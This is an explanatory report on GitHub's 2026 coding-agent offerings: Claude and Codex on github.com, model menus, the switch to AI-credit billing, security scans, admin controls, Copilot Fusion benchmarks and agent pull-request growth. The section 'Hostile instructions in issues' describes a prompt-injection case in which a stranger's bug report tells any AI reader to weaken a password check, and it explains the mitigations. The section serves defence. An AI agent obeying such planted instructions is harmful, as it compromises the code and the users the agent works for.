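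Suppose Ana's shop moves to another code hosting site. Git can copy the whole repository, including its history and the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files. The team can buy Claude Code and Codex directly from Anthropic and OpenAI. It could also use them in a JetBrains editor, which offers Claude, Codex and Copilot in its chat window and supports dozens of other agents through a shared protocol. JetBrains also has central control software for agents, and TechTarget noted in 2025 that most large business software suppliers were offering something similar.

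Other parts of the shop's work would be harder to move. Git does not copy the issue about discount codes or the discussion on Ana's pull request, so the team would have to export them separately. Git does copy the files that define the automated tests, but the team would have to rewrite them for a service other than GitHub Actions. The team would also have to recreate its branch protections and agent permissions, and would lose whatever Copilot Memory had stored about the repository. A small shop could probably manage this, but it would be a major project for a company with thousands of repositories.

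Most of these ties existed before Agent HQ. With Agent HQ, GitHub added a shared subscription, a common set of controls and a single record of what the agents did. The objection is therefore strongest for large companies that manage all their agents through GitHub. It is weaker for individual subscribers, who can keep the same repository, cancel Copilot and pay Anthropic instead.

GitHub also still allows code from agents that customers start elsewhere. Nadella told the Patels that he wanted to keep GitHub open to code from competing tools, and the volume of Claude Code's public work shows that developers can still bring that work to GitHub. Blocking those tools would push more customers into Copilot subscriptions, but it would also give them a reason to move their repositories off GitHub, which Palmer and Parikh were trying to prevent.

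## April to June 2026: model choice, charging by use and security checks

For the first ten weeks of the preview, customers could not choose which Claude model worked on an issue on github.com, because each outside agent ran on a single default model, according to *GitHub Agent HQ Model Selection* (Vaughan, 2026). On 14 April, GitHub added a menu of models for Claude and Codex. The choice of model began to affect customers' bills on 1 June, when GitHub replaced its flat price per session with a charge for the amount of text each model processed. On 9 June, GitHub extended its automatic security scans to code written by both agents.

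### Choosing a model and choosing an agent

Claude runs only on Anthropic's models and Codex only on OpenAI's. The menus had already changed by June, according to GitHub's documentation:

| Agent | Models on 14 April 2026 | Models in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | The same four and Opus 4.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano |

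Anthropic's Opus models cost more than its Sonnet models, and GPT-5.4 nano is a small, cheap model for light work. OpenAI also uses "Codex" in the names of some models, which adds to the confusion over the word. For example, a customer can run the Codex agent on GPT-5.4 or Copilot's agent on GPT-5.3-Codex.

By 1 May both menus also had an "Auto" setting that lets Copilot pick what GitHub calls "the best available model". Auto appears in each agent's own list and does not pick the agent, so it presumably gives Claude an Anthropic model and Codex an OpenAI one, though GitHub does not say so explicitly. Customers on paid plans get 10% off model costs when they use Auto in Copilot's chat, terminal tool, app or cloud agent. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* does not list the third-party agents among the products that get this discount.

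Copilot's own agent offered a wider choice of models. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent model picker for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) shows that from 19 February companies could run it on any of four Claude models or three OpenAI models. Individual subscribers had been able to choose its model since December. From 14 April a team could therefore run Claude Opus 4.6 in Copilot's harness or Anthropic's, and GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot's or OpenAI's.

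Suppose Copilot, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives Ana a clumsy fix for the shop's order history. She can switch Copilot to Opus 4.6 and keep the same harness, so she can still correct the agent while it works. Or she can keep Sonnet 4.6 and give the issue to the Claude agent, which uses Anthropic's instructions and tools but doesn't let her steer it while it works. If she changes both the agent and the model and gets a better fix, she won't know which change helped.

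Before April, nobody could make this comparison properly on github.com because customers could not choose the model that Claude or Codex used. A comparison on a single issue is still weak evidence, since the same agent running the same model can produce a different fix on a second attempt.

### The flat price per session

At launch, a session with Claude or Codex cost one premium request plus the GitHub Actions minutes it used. GitHub (2025) had introduced this pricing for its own agent on 10 July 2025, saying it would be simpler and more predictable. The request charge stayed the same regardless of how many files the agent changed or how hard the task was, but longer sessions used more Actions minutes.

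According to GitHub's page on the old system, Copilot Pro included 300 premium requests a month, Pro+ included 1,500, and further requests cost $0.04 each. When a user asked Copilot's agent to change an existing pull request, that started another session and used another request.

The price depended on the model when Copilot's own agent did the work. GitHub multiplied the single request by a rate for each model, and an earlier GitHub page listed the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 as three. For the outside agents, the documentation of 1 May listed a price of one request per session and no multiplier, although customers could by then select Opus. If both pages were accurate, then for about seven weeks Microsoft in effect charged three times as much for Opus 4.5 in its own Copilot agent as in the agent of its competitor Anthropic.

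### AI credits from 1 June

On 27 April 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that every Copilot plan would move to charging by use on 1 June. The new unit, the AI credit, is worth one US cent. GitHub calculates the number of credits from the model used and how many tokens it reads and writes. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

A coding agent uses many more tokens than its final changes contain. At each step, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the files and test results it has already read. To avoid reprocessing all of this, the company running the model caches the earlier part. In GitHub's June price list, tokens read from the cache cost a tenth as much as new input, while output costs 4.5 to 8 times as much as new input. For Anthropic's models, the list also includes a charge for writing text to the cache.

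Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's product chief, explained the change by noting that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a customer the same. GitHub had absorbed much of the extra cost of long sessions, and Rodriguez called the old system "no longer sustainable". The week before, GitHub had put temporary limits on individual plans and stopped companies from buying Copilot Business online, which suggests that the strain was real. It started reopening Business and Enterprise sign-ups to new customers paying by card or PayPal on 1 September.

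The change also moved the risk of paying for wasted work from GitHub to its customers. If Claude spent 50 minutes on a mistaken idea in March, GitHub covered most of the cost of the tokens. From June, the customer paid for them, either from the monthly allowance or as an extra charge.

GitHub kept subscription prices the same and at first gave each plan credits worth exactly its price. Customers asked whether that would be enough, and in May GitHub (2026) raised the allowances for individuals and added a larger plan, Copilot Max:

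| Plan | Price per month | Credits in the April announcement | Credits from 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | No such plan yet | $200 |
| Business | $19 per user | $19 | $30 until the end of August for existing customers, then $19 |
| Enterprise | $39 per user | $39 | $70 until the end of August for existing customers, then $39 |

On individual plans, GitHub promises never to change the part of the credit allowance that matches the subscription price. It calls the rest a "flex allotment" and says it will vary with the cost of AI. The flex allotment makes up a third of the Pro allowance and half of the Max allowance. Unused credits expire at the end of the month on every plan.

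Companies' credits go into a shared pool, so a programmer who rarely uses Copilot leaves more for colleagues. Customers can limit the sharing. The Indiana Office of Technology, for example, which buys Copilot for the state's agencies, lets each agency draw only as many credits as its own seats contribute. On 1 June, GitHub also introduced budgets for individual users, which cap a person's total use of credits, including those that come with the plan (GitHub, 2026).

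Under the old system, customers who had used up their premium requests could keep working with a cheaper model. GitHub ended this in June. A Pro subscriber who runs out of credits now has to buy more, move to a bigger plan or wait for the next month.

Subscribers who had prepaid for a year of Pro or Pro+ stayed on premium requests until their plans ran out, but GitHub raised the rates for its models. Each of their prompts to Claude or Codex uses one premium request multiplied by the model's rate, and each Copilot review uses 13.

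### The cost of one issue with three agents

When Ana assigned the missing order to Claude, Codex and Copilot together, she started three sessions. Their cost under the new system depends on how many tokens each agent uses, which varies a great deal. As an example, suppose every session uses:

- 200,000 tokens of new input, such as files and test results, which Anthropic's models also write to the cache
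- 1.8 million tokens of input from the cache, as the harness sends the conversation again at each step
- 20,000 tokens of output

Copilot and Claude both run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Codex runs on GPT-5.3-Codex. GitHub's *How model pricing works* listed June prices per million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 cost $3.75 for input written to the cache, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. GPT-5.3-Codex cost $1.75 for new input, $0.175 for cached input and $14 for output.

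| Session | Old price | New input | Cached input | Output | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1 request | $0.75 | $0.54 | $0.30 | $1.59 |
| Claude | 1 request | $0.75 | $0.54 | $0.30 | $1.59 |
| Codex | 1 request | $0.35 | $0.32 | $0.28 | $0.95 |
| All three | 3 requests ($0.12) | $1.85 | $1.40 | $0.88 | $4.13 |

The three drafts cost about 34 times as much as before, if the earlier requests are valued at the old price of an extra request. A Pro subscription's monthly allowance used to cover 100 such issues and now covers three. On Pro+, the number fell from 500 to 16. Actions minutes are extra under both systems.

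The token counts affect this calculation more than anything else. With five times as many tokens in each session, the three drafts cost $20.63, more than a month's Pro allowance. With a fifth as many, they cost $0.83, still about seven times the price under the old system, which was 12 cents regardless of token count.

The choice of model also has a large effect on the price. If Ana runs Codex on GPT-5.4 nano, its session costs about 10 credits instead of 95, though the small model may not fix the bug. If she moves Copilot and Claude up to Opus 4.5, the total for the three sessions rises to $6.25. Identical tokens on the same model cost the same in Copilot and Claude, so the agent affects the price only through the number of tokens its harness uses. A harness that reads half the repository before editing now costs the customer more.

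Prices have since fallen. In late November 2026, GitHub's *How model pricing works* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at $2.50 for input written to the cache, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. The same three sessions would cost $2.64 on these models, if all three agents offer them.

An automatic review of each draft can cost more than the draft. GitHub estimates that a Copilot code review averages $1.50 in credits at the "Balanced" level, the default from 28 September, and $0.25 at "Lite". Three Balanced reviews would add about $4.50 to Ana's bill.

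A company probably still pays more for the time a programmer spends reading three drafts than for the credits, but someone paying $10 a month runs out of credits before running out of time to read the drafts.

### Objections to the new prices

When the new prices took effect, some subscribers said they had used up a month's credits in less than a day, according to Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026). Others posted estimates from GitHub's preview tool that put a month of their earlier use at thousands of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* described users who ran through much of their allowance despite being "super cautious".

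These accounts come from people who chose to post them, and heavy users had the most to complain about, so the posts don't show what happened to a typical customer's bill. They are still believable, because the fairly ordinary session in the example above is enough to cause a 34-fold rise, and a longer one easily causes a rise of more than 100-fold. The posts also date from after GitHub raised the allowances in May.

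Tom's Hardware also pointed out that the cost is hard to predict. Before a session begins, Ana knows the price of a token but not how many tokens the agent will need, and if the issue is vague, the agent can end up going through dozens of files. GitHub now offers session limits that cap spending on a task, but if the agent reaches the limit before it finishes, Ana may have to pay without getting a working fix.

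TechSpot reported that many developers were reconsidering how often they used AI. Running several agents on one issue is an obvious thing to give up. GitHub had encouraged this practice in February, when a second or third opinion cost four cents. Four months later, GitHub made it one of the more expensive ways to use Copilot.

### Security scans for Claude and Codex

On 9 June GitHub began scanning code from third-party agents, as it had done with Copilot's code since October 2025. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* describes three checks that run before the agent finishes its pull request.

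The security checks are a CodeQL scan, a search for passwords and keys (secret scanning) and a lookup of new outside packages. CodeQL can catch, for example, a database query that includes unsanitized user input. According to the documentation, the package check searches GitHub's Advisory Database for malware reports and for vulnerabilities rated "High" or "Critical", so a package with a moderate flaw can pass.

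If a scan finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it. Suppose Codex adds a payment method to the shop and writes the payment company's secret key directly into a test file. Secret scanning detects the key, and Codex changes the test to read it from a protected setting. The file no longer contains the key, but if Codex had already pushed the earlier version, the key would still be in the branch's history, and Ana's team should cancel it and create a new one.

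The scans have gaps. CodeQL would probably miss a discount that customers can apply twice, because the code may be technically sound but do the wrong thing. The checks for Copilot's agent also include a Copilot code review, which GitHub did not include in the June release for Claude and Codex. An attempted repair may fail or break something else, so reviewers still need to read the result.

GitHub said its scans of Copilot's code had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October. It did not say how many pull requests it had scanned or how many of the problems were false alarms, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent makes a dangerous mistake.

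The scans are on by default and don't require a license for GitHub Advanced Security, GitHub's paid security tools. They follow each repository's settings for Copilot. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) describes a March change that let repository administrators switch off individual checks, for instance where CodeQL takes too long. A check that an administrator switched off then, with only Copilot in mind, was also off for Claude and Codex in June.

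### Protection between February and June

In the four months before the June release, customers could easily have thought that the outside agents already had these scans. In October 2025 Rodriguez told VentureBeat that GitHub was giving partner agents its security controls. On 1 May 2026 GitHub still promised in its documentation that these agents had "the same security protections, mitigations, and limitations" as Copilot's agent. But the page had no section on scanning, and GitHub presented the scans as new for these agents when it announced them in June. GitHub called the June release "generally available", so some customers may have tested the scans earlier, but there is no sign of an earlier public release.

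Claude and Codex worked in the same restricted environment as Copilot from the start. They ran on a temporary machine with limited internet access, could push only to their own branch and could not merge anything. GitHub (2026) stressed in February that all their output would arrive as drafts for people to review. The repository's own workflows did not run until a person approved them.

These limits reduce the harm an agent's mistakes can do, but they don't help find the mistakes. To find flaws in Claude's code before June, a team had to rely on its reviewers, its tests and any scanning it had set up. A company that already ran CodeQL on every pull request lost little, because those scans covered Claude's pull requests once someone had approved the workflow. A small team that relied on the checks built into Copilot's agent lost them when it chose Claude. Ana would have seen no warning about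 this in the menu where she selected an agent.

### What administrators can control and see

According to the documentation, the policies that allow or forbid Claude and Codex on GitHub still did not cover local agents in VS Code in June. There is also no indication that GitHub's new scans run during local sessions. If a developer runs Claude on their own computer, the code reaches GitHub only when someone pushes it, and it then goes through whatever checks the repository applies to a person's work.

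The audit log is also less informative about local work than about cloud agents, which it identifies by name. A local agent normally works with the programmer's own permissions, so a push would be logged under Ana's name even if Claude wrote every line. A company therefore cannot fully measure how much of its code comes from agents using this log.

The list of installed apps doesn't include Claude or Codex. An administrator can instead check the "Partner Agents" settings to see whether the agents have permission to work, and the log to see what they have done in cloud sessions.

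Budgets can limit some of the work that the agent policies don't cover. A local session that uses the company's Copilot subscription consumes credits, so a budget can stop it when the credits run out. The budget has no effect on a programmer who pays for Claude through a separate Anthropic key.

On 28 August GitHub (2026) announced plans to combine Copilot's cloud agent with Copilot Chat on github.com and in the mobile app, no earlier than 28 September, and to replace their separate policies with one that is on by default. Companies that opt out will lose Copilot in both places. Administrators will no longer be able to let staff ask Copilot questions in the browser while forbidding it to change code in the cloud. GitHub will also keep chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days. GitHub did not explain in the announcement how the separate switches for Claude and Codex fit into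 the new policy.

### Hostile instructions in issues

An agent reads text from many people, some of whom may want to misuse the agent. Suppose the shop publishes its checkout code so that anyone can read it and open an issue. A stranger reports a real bug and adds an instruction for any AI system reading the report to also weaken the password check. Ana skims the issue, recognizes the bug and assigns it to Claude.

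The danger arises because a model receives Ana's request, the team's rules and the stranger's sentence as text in the same conversation. Developers train models to follow the user and ignore instructions in other material, but the training does not always work. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The hostile text can also be in a comment, a file, an outside package or a web page that the agent opens.

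GitHub's published safeguards mostly limit what a misled agent can do. A firewall, on by default, blocks connections to internet addresses outside the approved list, so the agent can't easily send the shop's code or keys to the stranger's server. GitHub also destroys the machine after each session, so nothing the agent installed there can affect the next one. Branch limits keep the agent's changes out of the main code, and the delay before workflows run keeps those changes away from any secrets the workflows can use.

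Teams can weaken these protections without meaning to. Every address an administrator adds to the approved list is another place where data could go. Connecting the agent to a customer database through MCP gives it more data to leak, and on a public repository the agent could leak that data by writing it in a pull request. The setting GitHub added in March to skip workflow approval removes a chance for someone to notice a strange change.

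The firewall also doesn't stop the stranger in the example, whose attack doesn't need the agent to send anything out. The attack succeeds if a colleague approves the pull request without noticing the weaker password check. CodeQL might detect the weaker check if the change matches a known pattern. Otherwise the team depends on a reviewer asking why a fix to the checkout page changes the login code.

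Assigning the issue to three agents gives only limited protection, because all three read the same hostile sentence. If only one follows it, comparing the results may expose the extra change, but if all three do, their agreement could make the change look like a necessary part of the fix. Ana would do better to read a stranger's issue in full before assigning it, including any text that GitHub hides in the normal view, or to write a new issue in her own words.

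## June to December 2026: the other promised agents, Copilot Fusion and the rise in agent pull requests

In October 2025 GitHub promised coding agents from five companies. By early December 2026 it had delivered two, Claude and Codex, and there was no sign of the agents from Google, Cognition and xAI. GitHub spent much of the second half of 2026 on other work, letting makers of developer tools build agents on top of Copilot and launching Copilot Fusion, which chooses between different companies' models for the customer.

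### The agents from Google, Cognition and xAI

In February GitHub said it was still working with the other three companies. Its late June documentation page *About third party coding agents* gives settings and models only for Claude and Codex. GitHub does not appear to have announced any of the other agents since.

| Company | Coding agent | Available through Copilot on GitHub | Company's models in Copilot |
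|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Since February 2026 | Claude |
| OpenAI | Codex | Since February 2026 | GPT |
| Google | Jules | No sign of a release | Gemini |
| Cognition | Devin | No sign of a release | None found |
| xAI | GitHub gave no name | No sign of a release | None found |

Copilot offers Google's models but not Google's agent, Jules. In November, GitHub (2026) added Gemini 4 Carbon to every paid plan except the basic Pro plan. Ana can therefore have a Google model fix a bug in her shop, but only in Copilot's harness. She can't assign the issue to Jules, although Google's Kathy Korevec had said customers would be able to.

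Amplifying's *Agent Trends* counted about 27,000 pull requests from Jules and 8,700 from Devin in public GitHub repositories during one week in late October. The two agents' users presumably start this work in Google's and Cognition's own products and pay those companies for it, as Claude Code users pay Anthropic.

GitHub has shown even less progress on the promised xAI agent. In a comparison of models in Copilot's harness, it listed the GPT, Claude, Gemini and MAI (Microsoft's own) families, but none from xAI. GitHub has not explained what happened to the three agents or said that it has given up on them.

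### Agent apps from nine partners

On 2 June 2026, at Microsoft's Build conference, GitHub (2026) introduced agent apps, another way for outside companies to offer agents on its site. It named nine partners: LaunchDarkly, Bright, Amplitude, Sonar, Endor Labs, Octopus Deploy, Packfiles, PagerDuty and Miro. They mostly sell tools that development teams use alongside their code. PagerDuty, for example, alerts staff when a service fails, and Sonar checks code for flaws.

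According to GitHub's *agent apps*, an agent app runs on Copilot cloud agent rather than its own harness, and the partner can supply a prompt, a model, some tools and an MCP connection to its own systems. An agent app is therefore closer to a version of Copilot customized by another company than to Claude or Codex.

Suppose Ana's shop wants to try a new checkout page on a tenth of its customers. Her team needs a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. She mentions the partner's agent in a comment on her pull request. The agent adds the flag to the code, then sets up the matching control in the partner's system.

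The first time Ana uses the app, she must authorize it to act on her behalf. GitHub then identifies her to the partner's server, so she has no extra password or key to manage. She could also have started the agent by assigning it an issue or selecting it in the Agents tab. The session uses AI credits from her Copilot subscription, at the same rates as Copilot's own agent.

To use an agent app, a team must install it from GitHub's Marketplace and approve its agent features. If the team's organization belongs to an enterprise, an administrator must also turn on a separate policy for agent apps. The extra step is worthwhile because each app connects the company's code to another supplier's systems, where information from the repository could end up.

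After the 2025 announcement, the analyst Jason Andersen asked what Agent HQ could offer business software companies that don't sell language models. Agent apps are a partial answer, though neither of Andersen's examples, SAP and Salesforce, was among the first nine. GitHub said that "over the coming months" it would let anyone build agent apps, including companies that want one only for their own staff. Agent apps were still in public preview in late June.

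### The preview and the name Agent HQ

The June documentation also described Claude and Codex as in public preview, more than four months after their launch. There is no sign that GitHub has since declared them generally available, so they were probably still in preview in December. The "generally available" label on the June security scans applied only to the scans, not to the agents.

GitHub has largely stopped using the name Agent HQ. Its June documentation refers to "third-party coding agents" and "partner agents", which customers start from the Agents tab. Product chief Mario Rodriguez did not use the name in his announcement at Build, which was largely about running several agents at once. GitHub does not seem to have formally retired the name, and the features it covered still exist under their own names.

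### New places to run agents

At Build, GitHub also released the Copilot app, a desktop program, as a technical preview. Its My Work page lists a programmer's agent sessions, issues and pull requests from several repositories. Each session has its own Git worktree, as background sessions in VS Code do. In October, GitHub (2026) added projects, in which Copilot runs as many agents as a larger job needs, across several repositories if necessary. The app uses Copilot's harness, and GitHub's announcements do not mention running the Claude or Codex agents in it.

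Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool from GitHub's research group, runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions. A team describes a recurring task in plain English, and the tool turns the description into an ordinary Actions workflow. Ana's team could use it to have an agent investigate every failed test, without anyone assigning the work. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the tool left preview on 28 October and works with GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans.

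### How Copilot Fusion chooses models

By the summer of 2026 a Copilot customer could choose from more than 20 models. GitHub's Auto setting could already pick one model for a task. On 4 September GitHub went further with a research preview called HydraFusion, which can use several models on the same task. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes how it estimates what a request needs in reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use, then picks one of three workflows:

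- Single: one model does the whole task.
- Cascade: a cheaper model makes the first attempt and a quality check accepts or rejects it. If the check rejects it, a stronger model takes over.
- Critique: one model writes a draft, a model from a different family reviews it, and the first model revises it once.

If Ana asks for a spelling correction on the checkout page, a single inexpensive model should be enough. For the missing order in the shop's order history, HydraFusion might choose a cascade. The cheaper model corrects the page calculation, but a check finds that the last page is still wrong, so a stronger model works on the problem. Ana sees only the final result and doesn't have to arrange the steps.

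GitHub gives the reviewing model no tools, because a reviewer that could edit files might damage a correct solution. Each step has a time limit, and HydraFusion applies no changes if the user cancels the task or the result fails validation. GitHub also adds up the cost of every step, including failed attempts, because a cheap first draft saves no money if a more expensive model usually has to redo the work.

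GitHub used beam search to find the rules for choosing a workflow, rather than setting them by hand. Beam search keeps the most promising candidates at each stage and builds on them. The researchers compared each candidate set of rules with a fixed baseline on quality, cost and types of failure.

GitHub (2026) released Copilot Fusion at its Universe conference on 28 October. Fusion combines HydraFusion with the technology behind Auto. It appears in the model menu, although it is not a model. The user picks an effort level (Standard, High or Max), and Fusion selects the models for each prompt. At launch it worked in VS Code, the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and JetBrains editors, on every Copilot plan.

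Customers pay the normal rate for each model Fusion uses, less a temporary 30% discount on paid plans. Administrators can remove a model from Fusion without blocking it elsewhere in Copilot, and can make Fusion the default for their staff. Hari Pokhrel, an engineer at AT&T, said in the announcement that developers there used to pick a powerful model for a hard task and then forget to switch back. Pokhrel said Fusion Standard had reduced that waste, but gave no figures.

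### Fusion's test results

In September, GitHub compared HydraFusion with Claude Opus 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, on three sets of programming tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Estimated cost compared with Opus 5 | Success rate compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | Multi-step work in a terminal | 67% lower | 4.9 points higher |
| DeepSWE | Changes across large repositories | 36% lower | 1.5 points lower |
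| CheckpointBench | Conversations based on real Copilot sessions | 65% lower | 0.1 points lower |

These results probably overstate HydraFusion's performance. GitHub had tuned it on the same three benchmarks and reported only the best configuration. It also ran every model at a medium reasoning level, so Opus 5 was not at full effort. GitHub wrote that TerminalBench 2.1 was becoming too easy to show differences between the best systems. The savings were much smaller on DeepSWE, which GitHub considered more demanding. GitHub advised users to start with well-defined tasks that fit in a single prompt, and said it would work on longer conversations next.

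The research firm Artificial Analysis tested Fusion independently for the October launch. It ran Fusion Max in Copilot CLI, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) also included Devin Fusion, a similar system from Cognition that combined Opus 5.5 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna:

| Coding agent | Overall score | Average cost per task |
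|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 62 | $11.42 |
| Devin Fusion | 62 | $8.00 |
| Copilot Fusion Max | 60 | $5.59 |

Fusion came close to Claude Code at about half the cost and with about half as many tokens. According to GitHub, it also took about 40% less time per task. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that Satya Nadella advertised savings of "up to 77%", but the independent test supports a saving of about 51%.

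The overall score averages three benchmarks, and Fusion's results varied across them. It scored 71 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any agent in the comparison. On FrontierCode, a set of software engineering tasks that Cognition built, it scored 51, behind Claude Code at 56 and Devin Fusion at 54. It did less well on technical questions about code, where it scored 57. A team that mostly needs changes to an existing program might therefore prefer Claude Code despite its higher cost.

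Opus 5.5 was one of the models Fusion could use, so the test compared two ways of using Anthropic's technology. The test did not cover the Claude agent inside GitHub.

In November, GitHub (2026) reported that Fusion Max had solved 71.2% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a newer version of the test with a public leaderboard. That was 5.4 percentage points more than Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Fusion cost 57% less than Opus 5.5 and 88% less than Fable 5.2. The lead is less impressive than the saving, because on the 66 tasks in the version that Artificial Analysis uses, 5.4 points would be a difference of three or four tasks.

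Fusion then took first place in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking on 4 December, ahead of 16 other agents. *GitHub's Copilot Fusion Tops Coding-Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 60 at $4.13 per task, while Claude Code with Opus 5.5 cost $12.61. Fusion had also scored 60 in October, two points behind Claude Code. Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests in between, so part of the change in rank may be due to the new tests rather than improvements to Fusion.

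### Choosing an agent or leaving the choice to Fusion

GitHub asked customers to pick an agent in February, and in October it also offered to choose models for them. Both options remain available, but they are not equivalent.

If Ana assigns an issue to Claude, she gets Anthropic's harness and one of Anthropic's models for the whole session. If she selects Fusion, she always gets Copilot's harness, but the models may come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft and can change from one prompt to the next. Fusion never routes her task to the Claude or Codex agent, so she has to find out herself whether Anthropic's harness handles her repository better than Copilot's.

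Fusion does save Ana reading time. When she assigned the missing order to Claude, Codex and Copilot, she had three pull requests to compare. A cascade can also produce more than one attempt, but a model judges the first and she reviews only the final result. She pays for every attempt in both cases.

The quality of a cascade depends on that judgment, because the task never reaches the stronger model if the check accepts a wrong first draft. Earlier tests of AI reviewers give some reason for concern. Fusion's benchmark scores already reflect such mistakes, so the checks must work well enough overall on those tasks. The scores don't show how well the checks work in a repository with few tests, where a model has less evidence for judging a draft.

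Microsoft gains more control if customers use Fusion, because they may not notice when GitHub replaces an Anthropic model with a cheaper one. A programmer who picks Claude, by contrast, is loyal to Claude and may later subscribe to Claude Code. In November GitHub added Microsoft's MAI-Code-2 to Fusion Standard, the level meant for everyday work. Nadella had suggested a year earlier that Microsoft might route work by cost in this way. Customers benefit from cheaper routing as long as the results stay good.

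*GitHub Copilot s'insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026), an analysis by the French trade publication LeMagIT, argued that GitHub still had to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. It said GitHub was betting on controlling agents well and giving them proven tools.

### Copilot for Enterprise customers without a subscription

Since 28 October, customers of GitHub Enterprise, GitHub's plan for large organizations, have been able to use every Copilot feature without a separate Copilot subscription. They pay only for the AI credits they use. Constantin reported that companies at first had to arrange this through GitHub's sales team, and that those with Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise could keep their plans or switch.

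A company with 100 programmers on Copilot Business pays $1,900 a month and gets $1,900 in shared credits, which expire at the end of the month. If the programmers use only $1,200 of credits, the company would save $700 by switching. If they use $2,500, it would pay the same either way, assuming the price of a credit doesn't change.

The offer therefore suits companies where many people use Copilot only occasionally. If "every Copilot feature" includes agents still in preview, a company could also try Claude or Codex with a few teams without first buying anyone a subscription. However, budgets matter more without a subscription fee as a rough guide to the monthly bill.

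### Agent pull requests in the 2026 Octoverse report

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), its yearly autumn report on user activity, came out during Universe and covers the 12 months to 30 September. In March, agents started 17% of all pull requests on GitHub. In September they started more than 40%, or 110 million, about six times as many as in March.

GitHub counts a pull request if its first draft came from an agent it can detect. The figure of 110 million does not measure lines of code, and GitHub treats it as a minimum (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). A person may have rewritten most of a pull request that an agent started. GitHub may also miss agents running on programmers' own computers, because their work arrives under the programmer's name.

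By a rough estimate from the rounded figures, pull requests with no detected agent rose from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Some of this growth probably came from agents that GitHub failed to detect, though programmers may also have become more productive or grown in number.

Agents' pull requests also tend to be broader, which can mean more work for reviewers. About 87% of them changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. Octoverse does not show whether the changes were any good. Microsoft's Jay Parikh said at Universe that what mattered was "completed work, not more code", according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

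These figures don't measure the use of Agent HQ, because GitHub counts agents wherever people run them, including Claude Code in a terminal and Codex in OpenAI's cloud. Claude Code alone opens far more public pull requests than Copilot's agent. GitHub does not appear to have published how many Claude and Codex sessions customers start through Copilot.

The timing also suggests that most of the growth happened elsewhere. GitHub said activity picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved and more people ran agents in the cloud, though it did not single out one cause. GitHub also began charging by use in June, which made many Claude and Codex sessions through Copilot far more expensive, but agent use on GitHub as a whole still grew rapidly.

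### The strain on GitHub's service

This work puts a load on GitHub, whichever company's agent does it. Each pull request can start automated tests, and agents often push many small changes. GitHub ran 45.4 billion Actions jobs in the year to September, according to Rojas. Programmers and agents made 34.3 billion commits, up from 12.9 billion the year before.

GitHub's engineers reported 7.38 billion commits for September 2026, more than five times as many as in September 2025. At Build, Rodriguez had put the figure at just over 1.4 billion a month. The two figures may not cover the same things. If they do, commits hardly grew between September 2025 and the following spring, then increased fivefold within months, although Rodriguez said they had nearly doubled in a year.

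On 17 August GitHub's service broke down for more than seven hours. Programmers could not push code or merge pull requests, automated tests stopped, and Copilot went offline, according to the Chinese news report *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (新智元, 2026). GitHub's chief technology officer explained the outage three days later. ChangeRadar's *GitHub*, a page that tracks news about the company, lists GitHub's post under the title *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. One press headline on the page attributes the outage to a "capacity shortage", because AI use had grown faster than GitHub's automatic scaling could handle. Another calls it a failure of critical infrastructure.

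Ana can't switch to Codex when an outage like this stops Claude, because Claude, Codex and Copilot's cloud agent all depend on GitHub Actions and GitHub's repositories. If she pays Anthropic for Claude Code and runs it on her own computer, she can keep editing and testing her local copy, but she can't push the changes or open a pull request until GitHub recovers.

In June Rodriguez had promised to "focus on availability first", but GitHub reported eight incidents that degraded its performance in October. By then, its engineers were rebuilding the systems that handle Git repositories so that large numbers of people and agents could work on repositories at the same time.
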